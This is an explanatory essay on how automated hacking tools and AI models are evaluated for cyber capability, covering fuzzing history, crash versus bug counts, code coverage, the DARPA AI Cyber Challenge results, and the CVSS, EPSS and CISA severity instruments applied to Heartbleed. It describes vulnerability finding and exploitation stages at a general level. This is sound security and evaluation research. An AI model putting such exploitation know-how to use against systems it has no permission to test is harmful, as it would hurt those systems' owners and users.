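# Vulnerability Counts and Dangerous-Capability Thresholds in Cyber Evaluation

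## Two reasons for testing automated hacking

Automated hacking is the use of software to find weaknesses in other software and sometimes to break in through them. Programs have done parts of this work for more than three decades, and in the last few years large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of it. Companies that make or defend software test these tools because they want to fix flaws before anyone abuses them, so they measure how well a tool finds flaws. AI developers and government institutes also test them because they worry about misuse, so they want to know which attacks a tool would enable someone to carry out.

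Suppose that a system examines a web server, the program that sends out a website's pages, and reports 100 flaws in it. Some of the reports will be wrong, and an engineer at the company that makes the server has to spend time on each wrong one before rejecting it. Human reports are often wrong too. An estimated 50 to 70 percent of reports are invalid on HackerOne, the largest platform through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company also needs to know which flaws to fix first, since it cannot fix everything at once, and how much each flaw cost to find. If the run cost $10,000 and 40 of the 100 reported flaws are real, the cost was $250 per real flaw, compared with $100 per reported flaw, excluding the reviewers' pay.

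A government institute worried about misuse learns little from the same list. It needs to know who can now carry out an attack that they could not carry out before. If free tools already find all 100 flaws, an attacker has gained a little time at most. A different model might find no new flaws but guide a beginner through breaking into servers whose owners never installed last year's fixes. Evaluators call this gain *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's ability from using a model, compared with the tools otherwise available.

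So neither a count of 100 nor a count of zero settles whether a system is dangerous. The count is still useful evidence, because a system that finds flaws experts had overlooked for years has a skill attackers would want. But to judge what that skill means for attacks, the institute also needs to know whether anyone can use the flaws, how much expertise the rest of the attack takes, and what defences an attacker would face, nearly all of which concerns what happens after a flaw is found.

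### From bug to harm

A programming mistake has to pass through several stages before it hurts anyone, and most don't get past the early ones. The table lists the stages and what evaluators measure at each.

| Stage | What it means | What evaluators measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A program does something its makers did not intend | Crashes and distinct bugs |
| Vulnerability | Someone could use the flaw to break a security rule | Vulnerability counts; the true-positive rate (the share of reported findings that prove real on review); severity ratings |
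| Exploit | An input or program uses the vulnerability to do something the system should forbid | Exploitability; scores on many hacking exercises |
| Intrusion | Someone gets into a system without permission | Steps completed in a simulated network |
| Harm | Somebody loses data, money, health or life | Losses after real attacks; before an attack, only estimates |

Bugs are easy to find. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an article by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the public bug database of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, listed more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013. The usual tool for finding more is a *fuzzer*, which feeds a program very many generated inputs and watches for crashes. A simple fuzzer uses no information about how the program works, and may just alter a valid input at random or try extreme values. The Carnegie Mellon researchers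 fuzzed 1,168 programs from a standard Linux installation in about 13 minutes and got 756 crashes. By examining where and how each crash happened, they traced them to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. With more than 14 crashes per bug, a tool's apparent success depends greatly on whether its makers report crashes or bugs. Code coverage, the share or amount of a program's code that a test has executed, is an even less direct measure of success, because a fuzzer can score well on it without finding any bugs.

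The researchers then ask software makers which of the 52 a developer should fix first. Their answer is the exploitable ones. In the programming language C, for instance, writing 12 bytes into a space declared to hold 11 is a bug but, on any sensible reading, not a vulnerability. An attacker can probably do nothing with it, because most compilers (the tools that turn source code into a runnable program) leave some spare room after the space.

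Definitions of a vulnerability vary. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page from a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. This includes bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as faulty code. NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects more than a dozen definitions from federal documents. One covers any software error that causes unintended behaviour, which would make almost every bug a vulnerability. Another is "the inability to withstand adversity". The US national database of vulnerabilities uses a narrower definition. According to NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, each entry must be a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that damages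 confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited, meaning that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or a service stops working. Here, a vulnerability means a software flaw that someone could use to break a security rule, which is close to the database's definition but leaves out hardware.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when somebody finds or uses it, but people also use the term in other ways. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* gives three definitions of a zero-day vulnerability. In one, which matches US government policy on disclosing flaws, neither the maker nor the public knows of the flaw. In another, the public learns of the flaw before the maker does. The loosest requires only that the flaw becomes public before a fix exists, even if the maker has known for months. Two people can therefore agree that a flaw is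 a zero-day and mean different things, which is a problem when a company advertises how many zero-days its system has found.

An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. A working exploit settles whether a bug matters for security, but organisations may differ on what a system should forbid. *Automatic Exploit Generation* notes that a company might count only exploits that let an attacker take control of a running program, while an intelligence agency might include information leaks and a safety board might include anything that shuts down a critical service. The paper's Debian example also defers the questions of whether anyone would realistically attack the program and whether the operating system's own defences would block the exploit. An exploit that works in the laboratory can fail on a *hardened target*, meaning a system with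 current patches and protections.

Many tests of this stage are *capture-the-flag tasks*, or CTFs. The organiser hides a string of text, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and the player wins by retrieving it. In one common format, players solve separate puzzles for points. In another, teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's. Scoring is easy because a player either has the flag or does not. But the organiser guarantees that there is a way in, and someone attacking a real target has no such guarantee. The puzzles also mostly test technical skills such as breaking ciphers, and seldom involve tricking an employee.

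An exploit gets an attacker past one barrier. An *intrusion* is unauthorised access to a system, though NIST's glossary definition also includes failed attempts. Intrusions do not require a software vulnerability, since a stolen password is often enough, so a model could help attackers a good deal without finding a flaw. Once inside, an attacker usually has to find out what else is on the network, gain further access rights and reach whatever is worth stealing or damaging. To test these long sequences safely, evaluators use a *cyber range*, a simulated network for attempting multi-step attacks. Ranges can combine real and virtual machines, according to NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, and can imitate the surrounding internet, with web pages, browsers and email. The people who build a range decide whether it resembles a real company's network, with staff watching for intruders.

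CERT/CC's examples of harm range from access to one person's private data to physical damage and bodily injury. Developers who worry about catastrophe consider only the most severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Nobody can test for harm directly, so evaluators have to make the case for it with a *threat model*, a stated account of who attacks, what they attack, by what steps and with what harm. Security reviewers face a smaller version of the same difficulty when they assign a severity rating to a vulnerability, because the rating is a forecast of harm.

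Uplift has no row in the table because it is a comparison between how far attackers get with the model and without it. An evaluator could measure it at any stage. *Autonomy*, how much of a task a model completes without human guidance, also applies across the stages. For example, a model might write an exploit alone and then need a person for everything that follows.

### Two histories

Fuzzing began one stormy night when a researcher was working from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line kept adding stray characters to the commands, and these surprisingly crashed ordinary programs. According to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a history kept by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the idea became a class project in autumn 1988 and a journal article in December 1990. For the report behind that article, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller,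 Fredriksen and So fed random characters to 88 standard programs across seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On the systems they tested fully, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung.

The researchers were mainly interested in reliability. A program failed the test if it crashed or looped forever, and passed if it did anything else, including giving a wrong answer. Security was a secondary concern. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that had opened a hole for the Internet worm, a self-spreading program of 1988, and the researchers thought that other bugs might point to future security holes. The pass criterion was crude, but anyone could apply it automatically to any program and compare the results. The Wisconsin group repeated the exercise on newer systems up to 2020.

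Meanwhile, companies began paying people to find flaws. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards for bugs in a test version of its web browser. Such *bug bounties* spread, and in 2016 the US government ran its own, "Hack the Pentagon". Bounties paid for each vulnerability and often required the hunter to supply an exploit as proof. The first widely recognised CTF took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

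The next step was to have machines write the exploits as well. In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues presented what they describe as the first system to get from a program to a working exploit without human help. It produced 16 exploits from 14 open-source projects, two of them for zero-days. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines played capture the flag against one another for more than eight hours. The winner, Mayhem, was invited to play against people at DEF CON the same week (DARPA, 2016). It came last of 15 there, though less than 2 percent behind the team above it (LegitBS, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, 2016). DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that use AI to find and patch flaws in open-source software.

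The tradition concerned with misuse is much younger, at least in its organised form. Its central documents are *frontier safety frameworks*, in which developers of the most capable models say what abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) first took effect on 19 September 2023 and had reached its eighth version by May 2026. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its own framework, which it used to track four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

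Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at about the same time, in November 2023, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States announced a counterpart inside NIST that same month, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fuzzing was by then more than thirty years old, and the new evaluators took many of their tests for hacking ability from the security field.

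### Where the traditions overlap

Capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) are the clearest example of a borrowed test. Security practitioners invented them for sport and training, and AI developers now use the scores as evidence about danger. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models could reach "high", the second-highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports the scores that accompanied the warning: GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a CTF in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Such a steep rise in three months is a reasonable ground for preparing early. But the scores measure the share of puzzles solved and don't establish who could do what with the model. OpenAI was accordingly cautious, saying it would plan as though each new model might reach the "high" level.

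The two kinds of testing also share people and money. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the AI Cyber Challenge finalists $350,000 in model credits, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Developers cite outside security firms' results in their reports on new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, works on shared threat models and thresholds for cyberattacks, and its *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes this work as relying on member companies' security expertise.

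Security researchers worried about attackers independently of AI developers. *Automatic Exploit Generation* presents its technique as a way for defenders to decide what to fix, but it also observes that faster exploit writing could affect a nation's capacity for computer warfare. It judges that the tools of the day were not yet ready to produce "weapons-grade exploits" against arbitrary programs. This amounts to a misuse assessment, since it compares the tools with what attackers need. The important contrast is therefore between the two questions, which only loosely divide security researchers from AI developers.

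One organisation can ask both questions about the same model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the top risk level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies test the model. It also argued that models this capable should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

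## Vulnerability counts and code coverage

A buyer comparing a tool that reports 100 flaws in a web server with one that reports 60 in the same server should ask what each tool's makers counted as one flaw, how they merged repeated reports of it, and who checked that the reports were right. The answers could easily show that the second tool is better. The buyer should also ask how many flaws the server had, because both tools may have missed nearly all of them.

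What counts as one bug is partly a choice. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) counts bugs by their fixes, so two crashing inputs belong to the same bug if one small fix stops both crashes. This is sensible, since developers eventually want a fix from a bug report. But programmers often put several fixes into a single update, so someone has to decide where one fix ends and the next begins. In their own experiment, Klees and colleagues split one update into five fixes.

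While a tool is running, nobody has yet fixed the bugs it finds, so its makers merge duplicates by rougher methods. Some treat two crashes as the same if the same parts of the program ran beforehand. Others compare the last few functions active at the moment of the crash. Both methods are quick but produce many errors.

Confirming a finding can also require running the same input more than once. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw crashed its program only when the program ran the same input a second time. The organisers ran every input 100 times, but competing systems that ran this input only once got no crash and discarded a correct finding, according to *SoK*, a review of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

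### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of reports that describe real flaws, and *recall* is the share of real flaws that the tool reported. If 40 of the 100 reports about the web server describe real flaws, precision is 40 percent. Security companies often call precision the true-positive rate, which can be confusing because statisticians use that name for recall.

Recall depends on the total number of real flaws. A tool that finds 40 flaws in a server has found 80 percent of them if the server has 50, but only 2 percent if it has 2,000. For ordinary software nobody knows the total, because reviewers can check the reported flaws but have no list of the ones everyone missed. An empty list of reports doesn't show that the total is zero, since, as *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) points out, even a completely broken fuzzer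 finds no bugs.

A buyer can therefore measure precision on any program, given enough reviewers, but can measure recall only on programs prepared for the purpose. Recall also matters more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders want to fix every flaw while an attacker may need only one.

### Why crash counts mislead

For years, many researchers who built fuzzers counted crashes. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzing, and found a problem in every evaluation. Only about a quarter of the papers counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs after using rough methods to merge duplicates. Seventeen did not report how many times the researchers ran each fuzzer, which was probably once.

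To see whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, a newer one based on it. They tested both on five programs for 24 hours per run, generally repeated each set-up at least 30 times, and used more than 50,000 hours of processor time in all.

Their most striking result concerns cxxfilt, a small programmers' utility. After AFL merged the crashes it considered duplicates, it still counted 57,142 as unique. Developers had kept repairing cxxfilt after the tested version, so the researchers built 812 later versions, ran every crashing input on each, and noted which repair stopped the crash. Nearly all the inputs traced back to nine repairs, an average of more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug.

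Comparing the last three active functions worked much better, leaving 595 groups for the nine bugs. But about 16 percent of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could miss a real bug. One of the nine bugs caused only two crashes in the experiment, and both fell into groups with crashes from other bugs.

These errors affect which tool is judged better. On cxxfilt, AFLFast produced far more crashes than AFL, a difference that two equally good fuzzers would almost never show by chance (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). But AFLFast found only slightly more bugs, and that difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

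A fuzzer's crash count can vary widely between runs because fuzzers make random choices. Over 30 runs on a program called nm, the median was nearly 1,250 crashes for AFLFast and about 400 for AFL. But one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run produced about 800, so comparing only those two runs would have made AFL look better.

A longer run reversed another comparison on the same program. Starting from three sample files, AFL had found nothing after six hours, while AFLFast had a median of four crashes. After 24 hours, AFL had 14 and AFLFast had eight. Both differences were statistically significant. The results also depended on the starting input. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small valid file, compared with 23 for AFL.

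Klees and colleagues traced crashes to fixes in only one program, so the ratio of 6,000 to one may be unusual. They also used crash counts to measure the effects of luck, time and starting inputs, and acknowledge that these effects might be smaller if measured in bugs. Still, crash counts almost certainly overstate the number of bugs. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found more than 14 crashes per bug. Böhme and colleagues, in a much longer experiment, began with 341,595 reports. Software merged these into 409 groups, which two engineers reviewed by hand and reduced to 235 bugs.

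### Programs with known flaws

Klees and colleagues recommend testing fuzzers on programs whose flaws the researchers already know. The list of known flaws is called *ground truth*. With it, researchers can measure recall for the listed flaws and see at once whether two crashes share a cause. They can create ground truth by planting flaws, reintroducing old ones, or making small automatic changes to the code.

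Planting flaws in a program gives an exact total, but planted flaws may not resemble real ones. One popular set of programs with planted flaws comes from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. Its programs do realistic jobs, but they average only 1,774 lines of code, while a real program can have millions. Another set, LAVA-M, consists of four real utilities in which a tool inserted 2,265 flaws. All are of one simple type, triggered when part of the input matches a particular value.

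Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) showed in *Magma* how badly this can distort a comparison. They ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, where one utility, `who`, holds 2,136 of the flaws. One fuzzer found 819 of them, another found 750, and the other five found one each. The first two have special techniques for matching particular values. A developer who relied on the total would conclude that these two are hundreds of times better at finding bugs, when they are mainly better at finding bugs that require matching such values.

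Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma to avoid the problem. They took 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed in seven widely used programs and put them back into recent versions by hand. Next to each bug they placed a small check that records whether a fuzzer *reaches* the bug, meaning the faulty line runs, and whether it *triggers* the bug, meaning the input also meets the conditions for the fault. A fuzzer can trigger a bug without *detecting* it, since some faults cause no crash.

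In 24-hour runs, the seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Recall depends on which total is used, because the researchers had inputs proving that a bug could still occur for only 54 of the 118. The fuzzers triggered 80 percent of those 54 and 36 percent of all 118, but some of the other 64 may be impossible to trigger in the newer code.

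Testing on old bugs also favours some fuzzers over others. One of the fuzzers being evaluated may have originally found some of the bugs, which gives it an advantage, while a fuzzer that is good at finding bugs everyone else missed gets no credit for it. And when researchers put many old bugs into one version of a program, one bug can mask another. Böhme and colleagues raise all of these objections, and add that developers may gradually tune a fuzzer to any fixed list of bugs.

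*Mutation analysis* requires the fewest resources of these options. Software makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". The score is the share of altered copies, or mutants, that a test can distinguish from the original. Researchers disagree about whether mutants resemble the mistakes people make. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them, and many others produce a wrong answer without causing a crash or security problem. A high score is therefore better evidence of thorough testing than of skill at finding vulnerabilities.

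In their own study, Böhme and colleagues instead ran the fuzzers first and then identified the bugs that turned up. This avoids favouring bugs that someone has already listed, but it takes far more labour and cannot measure recall, since the bugs that no fuzzer found remain unknown.

### What code coverage measures

Researchers often measure how much of a program a test has run by counting branches, the alternative paths the program can take at a decision. A login program does one thing if the password is right and another if it is wrong, so a test that tries only wrong passwords covers one of the two branches.

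Code coverage is attractive because it can be measured even when no tool finds a bug, and because a fuzzer cannot crash code it never runs. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 papers, 14 of which used it. Researchers disagreed about whether coverage predicts bug finding, and earlier studies had reported relationships ranging from weak to very strong.

Böhme and colleagues ran 10 fuzzers on 24 open-source C programs. They ran each fuzzer 20 times on each program, for 23 hours each time, using about 13 years of processor time in total. They picked the programs at random from versions with a history of many bugs, because fuzzers would have found nothing in most ordinary versions. They still excluded seven programs from the main analysis because at most two fuzzers found any bugs in each.

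Across the remaining 17, bugs accumulated as coverage grew. The average correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. But the correlation between ranking the 10 fuzzers by coverage and ranking them by bugs was only 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bug count, the two measures usually ranked them in opposite order on 10 to 20 percent of programs.

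An invented example shows how both results can hold.

| Hours | Fuzzer A: branches | Fuzzer A: bugs | Fuzzer B: branches | Fuzzer B: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 2 | 1,100 | 3 |
| 23 | 1,300 | 3 | 1,250 | 5 |

For each fuzzer, more branches always come with more bugs, so the correlation is perfect. But at the end, A has covered more branches and B has found more bugs. The correlation of 0.91 was measured over the course of fuzzers' runs, during which both numbers naturally grow. It doesn't show how fuzzers compare with each other at the end, which is what someone choosing between A and B needs to know.

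Results from Magma help explain the gap. All seven fuzzers reached one of its bugs, in the encryption library OpenSSL, within about 10 seconds, but they took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. A coverage measure would have given them full credit for that code after the first 10 seconds. Böhme and colleagues still consider coverage an excellent target for a fuzzer during a run, because bugs are too rare to guide it, and they recommend that researchers report both coverage and bugs.

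Longer runs did not bring the two rankings closer. The agreement was strong only for pairs of fuzzers that differed very clearly on both measures, and identifying those pairs requires counting the bugs. The results also may not carry over to tools that work differently from these fuzzers. A language model can read a function and flag a possible flaw before any code has run, so coverage may be even less informative to a buyer of systems built on such models.

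### The rising cost of the next bug

A count also depends on how long the tool ran and on how many machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with two fuzzers and almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same bugs in about half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time required perhaps twice as many machines for each new bug as for the one before.

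Some bugs are far easier to hit at random than others. Suppose the easiest bug in a program takes two hours of machine time to find on average, the next takes four, and the ones after that take eight, 16, 32 and 64. One machine running for a day will usually find the first four. Two machines provide 48 hours in a day, enough for the fifth, and four machines provide 96, enough for the sixth. The same tool therefore finds six bugs on four machines but only four on one.

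Results from Hazimeh and colleagues fit this pattern. All the fuzzers they tested reliably found 17 easy bugs within a day, while 19 of the 43 bugs that at least one fuzzer triggered took more than 20 hours on average. Extending the runs to a week also changed which fuzzer did best. Honggfuzz was quickest during the first day, but MOPT-AFL went on to trigger 11 more bugs, none of which honggfuzz triggered.

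However, a cost curve like this applies to only one method. A flaw that random changes almost never hit may be easy to find for a system that can read the code and work out which input triggers it. The best test of this so far is DARPA's contest, in which the competing systems combined fuzzers with language models.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

Seven teams' systems competed in the final, working without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The challenges were real open-source programs in C and Java. Organisers had planted flaws in most of them. These flaws were modelled on past vulnerabilities but newly written, so that they would not be in the language models' training data.

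DARPA (2025) announced in advance that a patch would count three times as much as a finding. According to Zhang and colleagues, a team could earn:

- up to 2 points for an input proving that a flaw existed, usually by crashing the program;
- up to 6 points for a patch;
- up to 1 point for judging correctly whether somebody else's report was valid;
- up to 7 points for linking the material about one flaw, with a penalty for any wrong link.

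Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, dropping to half at the deadline. The scoring did not require a working exploit, so the points measured at most the early stages of an attack.

The organisers also multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team with 90 percent accuracy lost almost nothing, and a team with 50 percent lost about 6 percent. An engineer who had to read the reports would probably penalise inaccuracy more heavily, but even this mild penalty decided second place. Theori's submissions were 44 percent correct, compared with 89 percent for Trail of Bits, according to the scoreboard that the programme's manager presented (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. These percentages cover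 every kind of submission and ignore duplicate proofs, so they are only a rough guide to the precision of vulnerability reports.

#### Which total to divide by

Together, the teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. The published success rates vary because the total used to calculate them changed.

| Result | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, first announcement | 54 | 70 | 77% |
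| Planted flaws found, corrected | 54 | 63 | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched, first announcement | 43 | 70 | 61% |
| Planted flaws patched, corrected | 43 | 63 | 68% |
| Patched flaws as a share of those found | 43 | 54 | 80% |

At the award ceremony, Carney gave a total of 70 flaws, covering 53 challenges from 28 projects. DARPA later corrected this to 63 "upon further review" and gave no other reason. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 flaws, in 48 challenges from 24 projects. They leave out five challenges that the organisers did not score because those challenges lacked the small programs a fuzzer uses to feed in its inputs. The seven missing flaws were probably in those five challenges, though neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm it. If so, 63 is the fairer total, since no team could have scored on the other seven.

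The systems patched 80 percent of the vulnerabilities they identified and 68 percent of all 63. DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly gives 68 percent as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified".

Even the total of 63 depends on what counts as one flaw. Five of the flaws were the same mistake at different places in a single function, and some systems fixed all five with one patch. If the organisers had counted them as one, the total would have been 59. The 86 percent recall is for seven systems combined, so a company that ran only one of them should expect less.

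DARPA presents the 86 percent as an increase from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws. The systems surely improved, but the increase does not measure how much, because the programs, flaws and rules all changed between the two rounds.

#### What a success cost

DARPA's figure of about $152 is the average cost of a successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement or a set of links. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which implies about 2,400 successes. With so few flaws to find, most of those successes must have involved flaws that some team had already dealt with. Dividing the same spending by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw.

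DARPA compares its $152 figure with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The $6,600 figure is a better comparison because a bounty usually pays for a vulnerability. It probably overstates what a company using one system would pay, since seven teams were paying to find many of the same flaws, but it leaves out the cost of two years of development.

#### Real flaws

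The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. They do not explain the difference, but it shows how much a count can change with further checking. Their list includes a memory leak and several cases of programs running out of memory, which some developers would treat as ordinary bugs. Neither count gives a success rate, because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained.

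#### How much was due to AI

Zhang and colleagues include people from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and from a company that helped organise the contest. They had access to the organisers' records, and their conclusions are less favourable than the headline numbers.

After the contest, the reviewers ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws. They pointed it at the right parts of each program, gave it up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and counted a flaw as found if any of three attempts succeeded. The fuzzer found 34. The AI systems found 22 that it missed, and the reviewers credit those finds mainly to language models. Some of these flaws required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which a fuzzer's random changes seldom produce. In 15 of the 22 cases, the systems also received information about which code had recently changed.

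If the AI systems found 54 flaws in all, they must have missed two that the ordinary fuzzer found. Individual systems missed many more, often because their software failed. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the contest, and the winner, Team Atlanta, built up most of its lead after that. The reviewers estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. The final score therefore measured reliable engineering as much as skill at finding flaws. The last-placed system would have looked impressive by crash count, because it produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources.

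Automatic tests also proved unreliable for confirming patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI tools and had people review every patch that passed the tests. The reviewers rejected 38 percent of one tool's passing patches and 46 percent of the other's. Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause, or changed what the program did. A patch count based only on automatic tests is likely to be too high.

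### Choosing a tool

If the flaws are known, the runs are repeated and the accounting is honest, counts can establish which tool finds more flaws, on which programs and at what cost. The contest gives maintainers of open-source software some guidance on all three. For a C program, an ordinary fuzzer is the obvious first choice, since it found 30 of the 40 planted flaws. In Java it found only four of 23, and the AI systems found 14 more, so their extra expense is easier to justify there.

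The overall winner, Team Atlanta, may not be the best choice for a Java project, either. Theori finished third but scored highest for finding Java flaws, and it spent about $32,000 in total, compared with about $103,000 for Team Atlanta. The comparison is not entirely fair because Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one of the Java projects, though a maintainer choosing a tool has reason to care about such failures too.

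The teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven systems were largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted Team Atlanta's system to run on local machines and used it to find 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

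## Severity and exploitability

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 40 of the 100 flaws reported in the web server. For each confirmed flaw, the company still has to find out how much damage exploiting it would do, whether anyone can exploit it, whether anyone is likely to soon, and whether anyone already has. People often conflate these questions when they call a flaw "critical". The security industry has a separate public instrument for each question, and their results can conflict for the same flaw.

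### Four instruments

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the US non-profit FIRST, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists. Some concern the conditions for an attack, such as whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand and whether a victim has to do anything. The rest concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems.

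The answers produce a *base score*. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* both warn that this score measures severity, not risk. A flaw that nobody has exploited therefore gets the same base score as an otherwise identical flaw under heavy attack. Analysts can adjust the score for current attacks and for their own organisation's set-up. If they don't, the calculation uses the values that give the highest severity, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The answers also require judgement, and an AI system may rate its own finding differently from the software's maintainers.

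A working exploit proves that a flaw is usable on the version and settings tested. Failure to build one is much weaker evidence that the flaw is unusable, since a more skilled person might succeed.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates the estimate daily from facts such as the flaw's age, the product's maker and whether exploit code is public. FIRST trains the model on attacks that network-monitoring companies have recorded. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that someone somewhere will try, successfully or not. FIRST cautions that EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do and the defences of any particular organisation, and that evidence of real attacks should override the forecast.

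Finally, some organisations keep catalogues of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched the best-known one in November 2021 and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. A flaw qualifies if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. CISA counts failed attacks as evidence of exploitation, but not the mere publication of an exploit. The catalogue doesn't measure the number of victims or their losses. Attackers seem to use only a small share of published vulnerabilities, but a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that they haven't used it, because CISA can list a flaw only if somebody noticed an attack.

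### Heartbleed on all four

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, shows how much the instruments' results can differ. The flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys.

| Question | Instrument | Result for Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | CVSS base score | 5.0 (medium) under version 2; 7.5 (high) under version 3.1 |
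| Can anyone use it? | Demonstrated exploit | Yes, within days of publication |
| Will anyone try soon? | EPSS | Above 90 percent, more than a decade later |
| Has anyone used it? | CISA's catalogue | Yes, listed in May 2022 |

Heartbleed's score of 7.5 is the sum of a number for damage and a number for ease of attack. The flaw gets 0.56, the maximum, for lost confidentiality and zero for integrity and availability, since it only leaks data. Its damage number is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. It gets the easiest value on all four conditions for an attack, so its ease-of-attack number is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which is rounded up to 7.5. If the flaw had also let attackers change data and stop the service, it would have scored 9.8.

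Version 2, in use in 2014, treated the leak as only a partial loss of confidentiality. A company that fixed flaws strictly in order of severity would have fixed Heartbleed only after every flaw rated "high", while thieves were already using it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The company could not have consulted the catalogue either, because it did not yet exist.

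### Automatic exploitation before language models

Of the four instruments, only the exploit can serve directly as a test of a hacking system, because a system either produces a working exploit or does not. The other three describe the flaw or how attackers behave.

In 2011, Avgerinos and colleagues' system produced 16 exploits, an early result in automatic exploitation. The system needed the program's source code and handled two well-understood types of memory flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that early work often relied on such restrictions. Researchers commonly limited the type of flaw, fixed the form of the exploit in advance or switched off some defences. The 2011 result did not show that a machine could exploit a hardened target.

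The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 simplified the target further. DARPA's organisers wrote small programs for a purpose-built operating system with only seven basic services, compared with hundreds in Linux. To prove an exploit, a competing machine had to take control of specified parts of the processor's state or read a few bytes of secret data, but it did not have to steal or damage anything.

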